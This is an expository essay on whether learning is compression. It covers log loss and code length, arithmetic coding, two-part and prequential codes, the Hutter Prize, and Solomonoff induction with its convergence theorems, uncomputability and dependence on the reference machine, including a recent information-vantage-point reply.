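# Compression as an explanation of learning and generalisation, and whether abstraction limits what a learner can represent

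## What it means to say that learning is compression

Data compression means re-encoding data in fewer bits. Machine learning is the study of programs that improve at a task with experience, and its central measure of success is generalisation, or how well a program does on data it did not see in training. Many researchers hold that compression and learning are fundamentally the same activity. On their view, learning from data means finding a shorter description of them. Learners can generalise, they argue, because a description gets shorter only by exploiting regularities, and regularities in past data tend to hold in future data too. The mathematical core of this view is undisputed, but several extensions of it are disputed.

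Barry (2026), in *Can gzip be a language model?*, contrasts a file of a million letter As with a file of a million random bytes. One short sentence describes the As completely, while the random bytes hardly shrink at all. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter funds the Hutter Prize for compressing Wikipedia text. The prize's question-and-answer page, *Human Knowledge Compression Contest*, gives an example with a pattern that is harder to see, a thousand digits that begin 14159 and end 01989. The digits can look like noise, and only a reader who recognises them as decimals of π can shorten the sequence or predict the next digit, since a short program prints all thousand digits and, if it keeps running, the next one.

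A counting argument shows why random files are hard to compress. A lossless compressor, one that allows exact recovery of the original, must turn different files into different archives. There are 2ⁿ files of n bits and only 2ⁿ⁻⁸ files that are exactly one byte shorter, so at most one n-bit file in 256 can shrink by exactly one byte. No compressor can therefore do well on every file. Its designer has to choose which files get short archives, which amounts to predicting which files the compressor will be given.

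### From predictions to bits

The link between prediction and compressed size is exact. If a predictor gave probability p to the symbol that then occurred, its log loss on that symbol is −log₂ p, which is also the ideal number of bits for encoding the symbol. A symbol given probability 1/2 takes one bit, 1/4 takes two, and 1/8 takes three. The sum of the log losses over a whole message is its code length, the number of bits needed to transmit it under a code agreed in advance.

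Take a source with four symbols, A, B, C and D, and the message AABA. Three predictors give it very different lengths.

| Predictor | A | B | C | D | Code length of AABA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 1 + 1 + 2 + 1 = 5 bits |
| Indifferent | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 2 + 2 + 2 + 2 = 8 bits |
| Bad | 1/8 | 1/8 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 3 + 3 + 3 + 3 = 12 bits |

Eight bits is what the message takes with no forecasting at all, at two bits per symbol. A bad predictor is worse than none.

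Arithmetic coding turns these ideal lengths into a string of bits. It represents a message as an interval between 0 and 1 and narrows the interval with each symbol, in proportion to the symbol's probability. Under the good predictor, A takes the lower half of the current interval, B the next quarter, and C and D an eighth each. The first A narrows the range to 0–1/2 and the second to 0–1/4. B narrows it to the third quarter of that range, from 1/8 to 3/16, and the final A leaves 1/8 to 5/32. The width of this last interval, 1/32, is the product of the four probabilities. The five bits 00100 identify the interval because every binary fraction that starts 0.00100 lies inside it. A receiver with the same predictor can recover the message from these bits. The number is in the lower half, so the first symbol is A. It is in the lower half of that half, so the second is also A. The receiver continues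 in this way until it has decoded four symbols.

Intervals seldom line up with binary fractions this neatly, but the waste is small. *Rationale for a Large Text Compression Benchmark* (Mahoney, 2009) gives a version that stays within one bit of the ideal length. If the code must also mark its own end, the overhead is still less than two bits, according to *Agentic System as Compressor* (Qin and Zhang, 2026). This overhead is for the entire message, so it is negligible for a large file. The predictor can also revise its probabilities after every symbol, as long as sender and receiver revise them in the same way from the same preceding symbols. Training a language model to minimise log loss on the next piece of text therefore also minimises a code length.

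A code can also be converted into a predictor, even if its designer never specified one. In a prefix-free code, where no codeword is the beginning of another, the lengths ℓ(x) satisfy Kraft's inequality: the sum of 2^−ℓ(x) over all x is at most 1. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) explains that the quantities 2^−ℓ(x) can then serve as probabilities, though they may sum to less than 1. Barry tried this with gzip, a standard compression tool that replaces repeated strings with references to their earlier occurrence in the last 32 kilobytes. He loaded it with Shakespeare, gave it the start of a speech, and searched for continuations that added least to the compressed size. Used this way, gzip is a language model, though a poor one. Its output has speakers' names in capitals, line breaks in the right places and stretches of plausible Shakespearean English,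 broken up by non-words such as "canq".

All of this concerns lossless compression. Lossy compression produces a shorter description from which nobody can fully recover the original. JPEG, for instance, stores colour in images at a lower resolution than brightness because the eye is less sensitive to fine detail in colour. Human memory seems to be lossy too, which might be a reason to start a theory of learning with lossy compression. Mahoney prefers lossless compression for text for practical reasons, since a lossy contest would need human judges and the savings would be slight. If a thousand sentences express the same idea, a compressor that can return any of them saves only log₂ 1000, or about ten bits. The Hutter Prize page adds that a lossy compressor becomes lossless once its designer attaches a table of corrections. These arguments don't show that a learner should keep everything.

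### The shortest possible description

Any particular compressor misses some patterns; gzip, for example, would miss the pattern in the digits of π. Kolmogorov complexity doesn't depend on a particular compressor, because it allows every computable pattern. It is the length of the shortest program that outputs a given string on a chosen universal computer, meaning one that can run any program. According to *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011), Ray Solomonoff, Andrei Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin independently developed the underlying theory, which made a formal definition of Occam's razor possible for the first time.

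No program can compute this quantity. If one could, a short program could use it to go through all strings in order and print the first whose complexity is at least 10,000 bits. But that program would itself be far shorter than 10,000 bits, so the string's complexity would be too, which is a contradiction. We can only approximate the quantity from above. Each better compressor lowers the known upper limit, but no general test can show when it has reached the true minimum. The known limit can be far above that minimum. Mahoney gives the example of a billion zero bytes encrypted with a strong cipher under the key "foobar". That short description specifies the file completely, but the file looks random to anyone without the key, and compressing it would amount to breaking the cipher.

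A string's complexity depends on the universal computer chosen to measure it. A program written for one computer will run on another if one adds a compiler of fixed length, so the string's complexities on the two machines differ by at most a constant that does not depend on the string. This constant is negligible for very long strings, but it may not be for the data a learner actually has. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) illustrates how the description gets shorter when the receiver already has more, using ways of conveying the text of *Hamlet*: the full text, a gzip archive for someone with the right software, a download command for someone online, or the three words "Text of Hamlet" for someone who has memorised the play. The paper also cites a result that, for strings of a given finite length, one can choose a universal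 computer to give the probabilities derived from it any shape. Despite the bound on the difference in complexity, two people using different machines can therefore disagree about which of two short strings is simpler without either being mistaken.

### Counting the model as part of the message

A predictor can be arbitrarily good if nobody counts its size. The Hutter Prize page describes a one-gigabyte decompressor that contains a copy of the target file and prints it from an empty archive. A fair measure therefore has to count the predictor's size, and there are two standard ways to do this.

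A two-part code consists of a description of a model followed by the data encoded using that model. Its length is L(M) + log₂ 1/P(X|M), where L(M) is the number of bits used to describe the model M and P(X|M) is the probability of the data X under M. Under the minimum description length principle (MDL), which Qin and Zhang credit to the statistician Jorma Rissanen's 1978 work, the learner chooses the model with the smallest total length.

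For example, suppose someone records each day for eight weeks whether a shop is open. The shop closes every Sunday and, in the fifth week, also on Wednesday. The full record takes 56 bits, one for each day. One model has a single closing rate for all days. The sender states the rate by giving the number of closed days, from 0 to 56, which takes six bits. Another model uses seven bits for a weekly pattern, one for each day of the week, and six more for the number of exceptions. A third model is the complete list.

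| Model | Bits for the model | Bits for the record, given the model | Total | Bits for an ordinary ninth week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One closing rate for all days | 6 | 35.6 | 41.6 | 4.2 |
| Weekly pattern with exceptions | 13 | 7.2 | 20.2 | 0.2 |
| Complete list of 56 days | 56 | 0 | 56 | 7 |

The single rate underfits. It takes few bits to state, but it misses the Sundays, so the record still takes many bits to encode. The complete list overfits. It reproduces the record perfectly, including the odd Wednesday, but every bit it saves on the data is added to the model. The list also stops at day 56, so each further day takes a full bit to encode. The weekly pattern has the shortest total length, and in this case it also predicts the ninth week best.

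One bit of model has to count exactly as much as one bit of data. According to the Hutter Prize page, if the models are unrestricted and a model bit counts half as much as a data bit, the best choice is always to store the data inside the model; if it counts twice as much, the best choice is a single universal mixture that contains nothing specific about the data. Many penalties in everyday statistics do not correspond to code lengths, and the page accepts them only where the analyst has already narrowed the class of models.

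Two-part codes are awkward for neural networks, which have millions or billions of weights. Greene (2026), in *Compression and Intelligence*, used ready-made language models to compress texts of at most 1.4 megabytes, but even the smallest model's weights took up 600 megabytes at one byte each. A prequential code does not send the weights. Sender and receiver start with the same untrained model and the same training procedure. The sender encodes the first piece of data with the untrained model, the receiver decodes it, and both train on it. They then have identical, slightly better models to use for the next piece, and they repeat the process until all the data has been sent. The length of the code is the sum of the log losses along the way, which is the area under the learning curve, plus the length of the short program for the learner itself. Greene traces the method to 1984 papers by Philip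 Dawid and by Rissanen, and to later work on neural networks by Léonard Blier and Yann Ollivier.

Suppose the predictor for the shop record keeps a separate tally for each weekday, starting each tally at one open day and one closed day so that it never gives an outcome probability zero. In the first week it has no data, so each day takes one bit, seven in all. The second week takes 4.1 bits and the eighth 1.4. The full record takes 25.2 bits, five more than with the best two-part code and less than half the plain record, although the sender never states a pattern. If the finished predictor, with all eight weeks in its tallies, encoded the same record again, it would need 11.9 bits. Yang and colleagues call the difference, here 13.3 bits, the regret of the prequential code. They treat it as a measure of how much the model had to absorb from the data, which is the role L(M) plays in a two-part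 code.

Both codes for the shop relied on an agreement, made before any data arrived, that weekdays might matter. Someone who had never heard of weeks could have used the same arithmetic and found a longer code. The agreement is an example of inductive bias, which is whatever makes a learner prefer one hypothesis to another when both fit the data.

A recent compressor, *tufazip* (He, 2026), uses prequential coding to reduce a billion bytes of Wikipedia to 105,388,353 bytes, including the decoder. Its model is a Transformer (the type of neural network behind current language models) with 163 million parameters, which at one byte each would take up more room than the finished archive. The archive can omit these parameters because the decoder repeats the learning and arrives at the same weights. It does contain 4.33 megabytes of weights from a smaller network trained beforehand, which serve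 as a starting point, so the scheme is a prequential code preceded by a small two-part code. *One gigabyte of Wikipedia losslessly compressed to 105.39MB with self-learning AI transformer* (Downing, 2026) reports that compression or decompression takes about a week on two Nvidia B200 chips.

### Four claims under one slogan

People who say that learning is compression may mean that prediction and compression are interchangeable, that compressing the training data guarantees generalisation, that good generalisation requires compression, or that intelligence consists in compression. Support for one of these claims does not automatically support the others.

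Prediction and compression are provably interchangeable, and Qin and Zhang cite textbook treatments of this result from the 1980s onwards. The theorem only relates a predictor's score on some data to the compressed length of the same data. A predictor that has memorised its training text will compress that text very well, but this does not show that it will predict or compress new text well.

Getting from there to new data requires the claim that compressing the training data guarantees generalisation. Solomonoff's theory of inductive inference (1964), which predicts with a mixture of all programs and gives shorter ones more weight, is the purest expression of the preference for short descriptions. Rissanen's MDL turned that preference into a practical rule for statisticians. According to the Hutter Prize page, one can show that the model with the shortest total length leads to the best predictions.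 Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist who has built a theory of curiosity on compression, writes more cautiously in *Driven by Compression Progress* (2008) that short explanations of the past "usually" reflect a regularity that helps to predict the future. He adds that prediction by MDL may approach the right answer more slowly than Solomonoff's mixture does. However strong the guarantee is, it requires that the code be fixed before the data arrive and that the length include the model. The one-gigabyte decompressor violates both conditions, and its perfect compression of one file is useless for any other.

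The converse claim, that a learner which generalises well must be compressing, is harder to pin down because it risks being true by definition. Ebtekar and colleagues point out that any probability distribution ν corresponds to a code in which x takes about log₂ 1/ν(x) bits, so whatever a learner prefers counts as "simple" in some language. Their example uses whole numbers from 0 to 18, with arithmetic that wraps round at 19. A function returns 4 for 4, 8 for 8 and 11 for 11. Both the obvious guess, f(x) = x, and the rival f(x) = x + (x−4)(x−8)(x−11) fit these observations, but the first gives 0 for 0 and the second gives 9. The first is one of 361 straight lines, and the second is one of 361 cubics that share their two leading terms. A learner that started with those cubics would pick out the rival just as easily, because nothing in the three observations favours the lines.

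They conclude that generalisation needs a bias from outside the data, and that the only known justification for such a bias comes from the theory of short programs, with length measured relative to the information a learner already has. This thesis is substantive because it fixes the language used to measure length. Without some restriction of this kind, the claim that generalisation requires compression rules out no learner.

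The boldest of the four claims is that intelligence itself consists in compression. According to Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), the belief that learning to compress well will lead to intelligence goes back to Hutter, who launched his prize in 2006. The contest now uses the same billion bytes of Wikipedia as tufazip. An entrant who beats the record by some percentage receives that percentage of €500,000. The latest record on the Hutter Prize's *500'000€ Prize for Compressing Human Knowledge* page is 110,793,128 bytes, or 0.89 bits per byte of text, set by Kaido Orav and Byron Knoll in September 2024. Payments so far total €29,945. Programs must run on a single processor core with less than ten gigabytes of memory and no graphics chips, which rules out tufazip.

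Hutter argues for the Hutter Prize with examples of what good compression would require. The prize's web page prints a passage on web documents with twelve words missing. Someone who knows no English can fill in a few gaps by matching nearby strings. Other gaps require grammar, a count of the types listed later in the sentence, or knowledge of markup languages. The more a reader understands, the more words one can delete without loss. In *Text Compression as a Test for Artificial Intelligence*, Mahoney (1999) made the argument formal using Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in written conversation. If a machine could compute the probability of every string of human text, it could find the probability of an answer to a question by dividing the probability of the question and answer together by that of the question alone. Its answers would then follow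 the same distribution as a human's, including the mistakes. The argument is sound for a perfect model, but it does not establish that a model one per cent better at compression is one per cent closer to passing.

*Towards a Better Hutter Prize*, an essay on Gwern Branwen's website, accepts the prize's premise but objects to the small file and the limits on hardware. It calls the scoring rule elegant and the contest practically irrelevant. Because the score includes the size of the model and the file is only one gigabyte, large models lose almost automatically. A model that is a terabyte larger and saves a hundredth of a bit per byte reduces the total size only after about 800 terabytes of text. The essay says the prize has had almost no influence on mainstream AI in twenty years, and proposes scoring models on future Wikipedia edits instead, since no one can have stored those in advance.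 A prequential code, as tufazip shows, avoids counting the weights, but the model still has to learn nearly everything from one gigabyte.

A deeper difficulty for the claim is that compression involves neither goals nor actions. A compressor takes in data and produces a shorter file. On the Hutter Prize page, Hutter defines intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and the formal version of his definition combines compression with the maximisation of utility. The compressor predicts what will follow from each action, and the agent then uses decision theory to choose the action with the best expected outcome. Mahoney summarises Hutter's result as a proof that optimal behaviour is equivalent to compressing one's observations, but in the set-up he describes, the environment also sends the agent a reward signal. Two agents with the same compressor and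 opposite rewards would therefore behave in opposite ways.

*Simple Algorithmic Principles of Discovery, Subjective Beauty, Selective Attention, Curiosity & Creativity* (Schmidhuber, 2007) postulates that intelligent agents do, or should, store all their observations and keep looking for shorter descriptions of them. In the 2008 version of the theory, an agent keeps its whole history and uses part of its computing time to improve a compressor. Whenever the new compressor encodes that history in fewer bits than the old one did, the agent receives a reward proportional to the number of bits saved. A separate reinforcement learner chooses actions expected to bring more of these rewards. Schmidhuber gives Newton's law of gravity as an example of a discovery that brings a large reward, because a short piece of code for the law shortens a great many records of falling apples and other objects.

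Schmidhuber's agent is rewarded for progress in compression, not for compression itself. An agent rewarded for compressible observations could maximise its reward by sitting in a dark room, where the unchanging input takes almost no bits to describe. An agent rewarded for surprise would stare at the random flicker of an untuned screen. Neither place allows any progress in compression, so Schmidhuber's agent earns no reward in either and moves on to data that it cannot yet compress but expects to learn to. He concedes that such curiosity may do harm in some environments, and for the purposes of the theory he assumes that a better explanation of the past is worth having.

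## Solomonoff induction and what is proved about it

Observations alone cannot justify Schmidhuber's assumption. In the example that Ebtekar and colleagues give, with whole numbers from 0 to 18, the three observations leave 16 inputs open. Each of these can have any of 19 values, so 19¹⁶ functions fit the observations. Exactly 19¹⁵ of them return 0 for the input 0, and the same number return each of the other values. A learner that gives all the fitting functions equal weight therefore gives each answer a probability of 1/19, just as it did before it saw any data. Encoding each further value takes log₂ 19, or about 4.25 bits, however many values came before it.

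Computer scientists call such results No Free Lunch theorems. They still apply when the learner tests functions on held-out data. Suppose the learner picks one of the surviving functions at random, checks it on a few held-out inputs, and repeats this until a function passes. That function's outputs on all the remaining inputs are still random guesses.

Past success does not help either. Suppose the learner has already faced a hundred such problems and seen the complete function behind each one. If we number the 19¹⁹ possible functions, the series of problems is itself a function from each problem's position to the number of its answer, so the same counting argument applies. Among the possible series that begin with a hundred straight lines, every function comes next equally often. Ebtekar and colleagues illustrate this with a toy model of evolution. An infinite population of creatures contains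 every function in equal proportion, and a creature survives the day only if its function returns that day's input unchanged. After inputs of 4, 8 and 11, all the survivors have a perfect record, but only one in 19 of them survives the fourth day, the rate expected by chance.

A learner that beats chance must therefore start with an inductive bias that did not come from data. Solomonoff proposed starting with a bias broad enough to include every pattern a computer can produce.

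### A mixture of all programs

The construction uses a general method for combining predictors. Each predictor in a list ν₁, ν₂, ν₃, … gives a probability νᵢ(x) to any sequence x. Each also has a positive weight wᵢ, and the weights add up to at most 1. The mixture gives x the probability ξ(x) = Σ wᵢνᵢ(x), and its forecast for the next symbol is a weighted average of the individual forecasts. After each symbol, the learner multiplies each predictor's weight by the probability that the predictor gave to that symbol, then rescales the weights.

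For example, suppose there are three predictors for a string of bits. The first treats each bit as a fair coin flip and has weight 1/2. The second predicts only ones and has weight 1/4. The third predicts alternating ones and zeros, starting with a one, and also has weight 1/4. The actual string is all ones.

| Bit | Probability the mixture gives to a 1 | Log loss on this bit | Total log loss so far |
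|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.75 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| 2nd | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.42 |
| 3rd | 0.83 | 0.26 | 1.68 |
| 4th | 0.90 | 0.15 | 1.83 |
| 5th | 0.94 | 0.08 | 1.91 |

However long the run, the total approaches two bits and never passes it. The predictor that expects only ones loses nothing, so the mixture's regret against it also stays below two bits, which is −log₂ 1/4. The same reasoning works for any mixture. Because ξ(x) is a sum of terms that are never negative, it is at least as large as each of them, so ξ(x) ≥ wᵢνᵢ(x). Taking minus the logarithm of both sides gives

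−log₂ ξ(x) ≤ −log₂ νᵢ(x) − log₂ wᵢ.

The left side is the mixture's log loss on the whole sequence, and −log₂ νᵢ(x) is the log loss of predictor i. The mixture's regret relative to predictor i is therefore at most −log₂ wᵢ. A predictor with a weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ can beat the mixture by at most 1,000 bits in total, or a millionth of a bit per symbol over a billion symbols. In *Solomonoff Induction*, the philosopher of science Tom Sterkenburg (2026) stresses that the bound holds on every sequence. The proof assumes nothing about where the data come from, so an adversary may choose them.

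Solomonoff's mixture uses every program as a predictor. M(x) is the probability that a universal computer's output begins with x when it reads its program from a stream of fair coin flips. A particular program of ℓ bits comes up with probability 2^−ℓ, which is its weight in the mixture. A predictor whose code fits into 1,000 bits can therefore beat M by about 1,000 bits at most. A two-part code would also use 1,000 bits to state that predictor, but MDL selects one model, while Solomonoff induction averages over all of them.

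### When the predictions converge

If a program of ℓ bits prints the sequence, the regret bound guarantees that M learns to predict it. The program's log loss is zero, so M's total log loss is at most ℓ bits, even on an infinite sequence. Each time M gives the correct next bit a probability of 1/2 or less, it incurs at least one bit of loss, so this can happen at most ℓ times. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) accordingly bounds the number of errors by the Kolmogorov complexity of the sequence. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives a looser bound of about 1.4 errors per bit of program, derived from a more general result about expected errors.

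The source can also be random, like a coin that lands heads 30% of the time, as long as some program can compute its probabilities. M's forecasts then converge to the true probabilities with probability 1. The key result, according to *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction*, is that the squared differences between M's probabilities and the true ones have a finite expected sum over all time, with an upper limit set by the Kolmogorov complexity k of the source. *Diverse Consequences of Algorithmic Probability* (2011) puts this limit at roughly k ln 2. For a source of 1,000 bits that is about 693, so the expected number of times M misses the true probability by more than 0.1 is at most about 69,300, even in an endless sequence.

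These theorems limit the total error but not its timing. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) argues that convergence is fast in practice if the sequence is not too complex. On a computable sequence, M gives the correct symbol at step t a probability above 1 − 1/t for all but a vanishing fraction of steps. Errors can still come late, because a short program can print a trillion 1s followed by 0s, and M will still favour 1 when the first 0 appears.

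Convergence also requires the assumption that a program could compute the source's probabilities. Sterkenburg quotes the statistician Mark Schervish's remark that nature, as far as he knows, is not subject to the limits on computation that statisticians face. The regret bound does not need this assumption because it only compares predictors with one another.

### Why no program can make these predictions

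In 1963 the philosopher Hilary Putnam criticised Rudolf Carnap's attempt to build a formal logic of induction. Putnam required a universal method of prediction to eventually pick up every computable pattern and to make forecasts that a program could compute. He proved that no method can do both.

Sterkenburg gives a short version of the proof. If a program computes the forecasts of some predictor p, another program can use it to build a sequence one bit at a time. At each step, it runs p on the bits so far and appends a bit to which p gives a probability of at most 1/2. Such a bit always exists, since the two probabilities cannot both exceed 1/2. The sequence is therefore computable, but p's forecasts never converge on the correct bits, because p gives each of them a probability of at most 1/2. This means p has a loss of at least one bit per symbol, while the program that prints the sequence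 has no loss, so the regret of p against that program grows without limit.

The bad sequence can be very ordinary. Suppose a predictor counts zeros and ones, starting each count at one. Its first forecast is even, so the recipe can begin with 0. The count now favours 0 by two to one, so the next bit is 1. That makes the counts even again, and the recipe continues 010101 for ever. Mixing in another predictor that predicts this pattern would fix this case, but the mixture has a bad sequence of its own. According to Ebtekar and colleagues, adding many such predictors drastically increases the computing time and still leaves the regret unlimited.

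Some programs in Solomonoff's mixture cause a problem because they get stuck and print nothing more. A mixture of all the programs that never get stuck would learn every computable pattern, but no program can list exactly those programs, because no program can tell in general whether another will run into an endless loop. Solomonoff's construction, which Leonid Levin made rigorous around 1970, therefore includes the programs that get stuck. A program that prints x and then nothing more adds to M(x) but not to M(x0) or M(x1), the probabilities of its two continuations, so these two can add up to less than M(x). Mathematicians call a function with this property a semi-measure.

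M is also semi-computable, meaning that a program can produce estimates of M(x) that never fall and that converge to the true value. The program runs all programs in parallel and raises its estimate whenever it finds another one whose output begins with x. A single program can list all the semi-computable semi-measures, and a suitable mixture of them is also semi-computable. For semi-computable semi-measures, then, a universal mixture can belong to the class over which it is universal, and Putnam's argument no longer rules it out.

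But the forecast probability of a 1 after x is a ratio, M(x1)/M(x). The estimates of both terms keep rising, so the estimate of the ratio can move in either direction at any time. Sterkenburg proves that no program can approach these forecasts even from below. If one could, we could build a sequence by writing ones until the rising estimate shows that the forecast for another 1 exceeds 1/2, then writing a 0, and repeating these steps forever. Each run of ones must end, because a sequence that continued with ones forever would be computable, and M's forecasts would converge on it. The full sequence is also computable, yet M gives the wrong bit a probability above 1/2 at every 0. This happens infinitely often, which contradicts the convergence theorem.

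A program can thus produce estimates of M's forecasts that eventually converge, but it cannot compute how close they are at any moment. Getting a forecast therefore requires stopping at some point. If a program determines when to stop, the result is a computable predictor, and Putnam's argument applies to it. The method cannot be used in practice if no program can determine this.

*Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) proves that a predictor can be arbitrarily close to the mixture on average and still have a total squared error that grows exponentially with the environment's Kolmogorov complexity in infinitely many environments. The proof changes the mixture's forecasts only after histories that are very unlikely under the mixture but certain to occur in one environment. That environment has so little weight that errors in it hardly affect the average. A low average gap is therefore weak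 evidence that a network trained to imitate Solomonoff induction will predict well in a complex environment.

### How much depends on the machine

M depends on the universal computer that runs the programs. The compiler argument for Kolmogorov complexity, known as the invariance theorem, limits this dependence. If a c-bit compiler translates programs for machine V into programs for machine U, then K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + c for every string x. The corresponding mixtures satisfy M_U(x) ≥ 2^−c M_V(x), so the predictor based on U loses at most c bits more than the one based on V on any sequence. According to *Realism about the external world* (2026), researchers in the field usually regard the choice of machine as largely insignificant and prove only theorems that hold for every universal machine.

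Sterkenburg points out that the constant becomes negligible only if one fixes the machines first and then lets the sequence grow. If one fixes the sequence first, one can find two machines on which its complexities differ by any amount, so the theorem gives a learner with finite data no guarantee against a poor choice of machine. For any two Solomonoff predictors, there are also infinite sequences on which their forecasts never converge.

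Leike and Hutter show that a bad universal mixture is easy to build. If an existing universal mixture keeps a small share of the weight and the rest goes to any predictor whose probabilities are semi-computable, the result is also a universal mixture. For example, the original mixture could keep a weight of 2⁻²⁰ while the rest goes to a predictor that forecasts a million ones and then only zeros. On an endless run of ones, the new mixture predicts the first million bits almost perfectly. It then forecasts a 0 with near certainty and loses at least 20 bits when another 1 appears. After that, only the original mixture has any weight left, and the forecasts recover. The general theorems all still hold, even though nothing in the data supported the forecast of a 0.

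One can also design a machine on which every program is longer than m bits. Leike and Hutter note that the upper bound on the number of errors is then more than m, so it does not rule out the learner getting each of the first m bits wrong.

The consequences are worse for an agent whose actions affect what it observes. Hutter's theoretical agent AIXI chooses actions to maximise expected reward under a Solomonoff mixture. Leike and Hutter take any computable policy, meaning a rule for choosing actions, and build an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy but gives no further reward once the agent departs from it. They give this environment most of the weight in the mixture. As long as the policy's expected reward stays above a chosen threshold, AIXI follows the policy, so it never gathers evidence that departing would not end the rewards. For example, if a task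 rewarded each correctly predicted bit and the policy got only every third bit right, AIXI would do the same, and random guessing would do better. A pure predictor does not have this problem, because it observes the next bit whatever it predicted.

Requiring a short compiler between such machines and an ordinary machine would not reliably exclude them. With a threshold of 1/1000, the rigged machine needs only ten extra bits to run the ordinary machine's programs, and the compiler in the other direction is also short if the policy is simple. To apply the requirement, someone must also first choose the ordinary machine. Leike and Hutter describe Markus Müller's 2010 attempt to find a natural weighting of machines from the lengths of the compilers between them, which failed because the stationary distribution it needed does not exist. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) instead mixes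 over the universal machines themselves. This yields the same class of priors as ordinary Solomonoff induction, so the choice of machine becomes a choice of weights. The computer scientist Michael Timothy Bennett builds on this dependence on the machine and argues that simplicity is a property of how one writes a hypothesis down.

### Whether simplicity does any of the work

M gives shorter programs more weight. Its supporters often say its success justifies Occam's razor, but Sterkenburg disagrees. The proofs of the regret bound and of convergence use one property of M, its dominance over rival predictors. For each rival, there is a fixed fraction such that M(x) is always at least that fraction of the probability the rival gives to x. Dominance requires only that each rival have positive weight. Both theorems would still hold, with different constants, if a thousand long programs each had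 more weight than any short one.

A theorem supports the argument by showing that three ways of constructing M yield the same class of predictors. The first feeds universal machines fair coin flips, the second feeds them flips of a biased coin, and the third mixes all semi-computable semi-measures using any computable set of weights. With fair flips, each extra bit in a program halves its probability, which makes M look like a formal version of Occam's razor. With a biased coin, a program's probability no longer depends on its length alone, even though the class of predictors is the same.

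Sterkenburg also doubts that M can serve as an ideal for practical machine learning. For any computable learner, one can choose a universal machine on which that learner is the only program that runs within a given limit on computation. Every computable learner therefore counts as an approximation of Solomonoff induction on some machine, so the claim that the field is moving towards this ideal would be true whatever learners it developed. As advice, the ideal amounts to including as many hypotheses as possible. The approximation also loses the guarantee of learning every computable pattern, which was the ideal's appeal.

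Sterkenburg's argument is convincing about the long run. With limited data, however, the weights matter a great deal, because the regret bound is 1,000 bits against a rival with a weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ and two bits against a rival with a weight of 1/4. Any learner that assigns weights to infinitely many programs also has to favour some of them, because the weights add up to at most 1 and nearly all of them must therefore be very small. The theorems do not determine which programs to favour, so a defender of simplicity has to explain why weights based on length in one particular language should suit a learner in our position.

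### Simplicity relative to what is already known

Ebtekar and colleagues, including Hutter, answer by explaining which language to use. They agree that there is no absolute notion of simplicity. Following the philosopher Gerhard Schurz, they ask instead which predictors are accessible, meaning that someone could come to use them. A program that contains next year's sports results would beat every forecaster who had to predict them, but nobody can write it today, so losing to it doesn't count against a learner.

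A learner's information vantage point is all the information it has. Formally, it is an infinite string q that the universal computer can consult while it runs. One can picture q as a snapshot of a hard disk and the web. M^q(x) is the probability that this computer prints an output beginning with x when its program is generated by coin flips. If q contains a Python interpreter, a program can use a short instruction to fetch it and then continue in Python, so the computer's original language matters much less. More data in q is not always better, though. Jorge Luis Borges's imaginary Library of Babel holds every possible 410-page book, so the directions to a particular book would be as complex as its text.

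The main result compares M^q with a rival predictor μ_p, where p is the rival's code. Let L(ν, x) be the log loss of a predictor ν on the data x. The information that p holds about x, beyond what is already in q, is

MI^q(p : x) = log 1/M^q(x) − log 1/M^(p,q)(x),

where M^(p,q) is the mixture with access to both strings. This is the number of bits that p saves in encoding x for someone who already has q. Theorem 3 of the paper is

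L(M^q, x) − L(μ_p, x) ≤ MI^q(p : x) − MI^p(q : x) ≤ MI^q(p : x).

Each inequality holds up to a constant that depends only on the reference computer. The inequalities mean that a rival can beat M^q on some data by at most the number of bits of information its code contains about those data beyond what is in q.

The proof uses the fact that a universal computer with access to p can run the rival, so M^p(x) is at least a fixed fraction of μ_p(x). The rival's advantage over M^q therefore exceeds that of M^p by at most a constant. The advantage of M^(p,q) over M^q is what p adds to q, and the advantage of M^(p,q) over M^p is what q adds to p. Subtracting the second from the first gives the advantage of M^p over M^q, which proves the theorem.

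The older regret bound depends on the length of the rival's code, while the bound in Theorem 3 depends only on how much information that code contains about the data. Suppose the rival is a short program with infinitely many random digits attached. Its code is infinitely long, so the older bound is infinite. Theorem 3 still gives a small bound because the digits contain no information about the data.

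A further theorem limits how much information about the unseen data an engineer can expect to write into a rival beyond what she already has. If a program r uses q and random bits to generate the rival's code, the expected information in that code about the data is at most the length of r, up to a constant. An engineer who adds 1,000 bits of new code to what is already available can therefore expect an advantage of at most about 1,000 bits. In the example with 19 numbers, it is easy to write a program that settles on f(x) = x after the first observation. No accessible program could single out the rival cubic before all three observations, because it would have to contain information equivalent to them.

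Past observations can go into q or stay at the start of the sequence, and the choice affects the predictions. After a long enough run of zeros in the sequence itself, M predicts another 0 with near certainty. If the zeros are in q and the learner starts afresh, the probability of a 1 never falls below a fixed minimum, however long the run. This is because the fresh learner must do nearly as well as any predictor judged on the new data alone, including a simple one that predicts a 1. Starting afresh gives a separate guarantee for each new task, but the bound on total regret then grows in proportion to the number of tasks.

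### What the reply settles

The reply gives a good answer to the question of which language should measure simplicity, namely the one that the learner's existing information makes available. Formally, this is still a choice of machine, because one can build any finite q into another universal computer and run ordinary Solomonoff induction on that. Ebtekar and colleagues give a reason for choosing one such computer over another. They also suggest a reference computer that keeps the constants in their theorems small, but people still have to agree on which one to attach q to. On a machine rigged to make every instruction long, even the instruction to fetch a better language would be long, so part of Leike and Hutter's problem remains.

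Sterkenburg's point about dominance also still holds, since the proof of Theorem 3 depends on dominance at the step where M^p has to do about as well as the rival. The reply adds a rationale for the weights, which is that short programs with access to q are the ones someone in that position could plausibly find.

The guarantee is also comparative. Ebtekar and colleagues say they cannot be sure that M^q will be accurate, only that no realistic alternative will be much better. If the data are noise, for example, M^q and every accessible rival will predict them badly. M^q is not itself accessible, because no program can compute its forecasts. The theorem shows that practical learners can't substantially beat M^q, but it does not show how close they can get.

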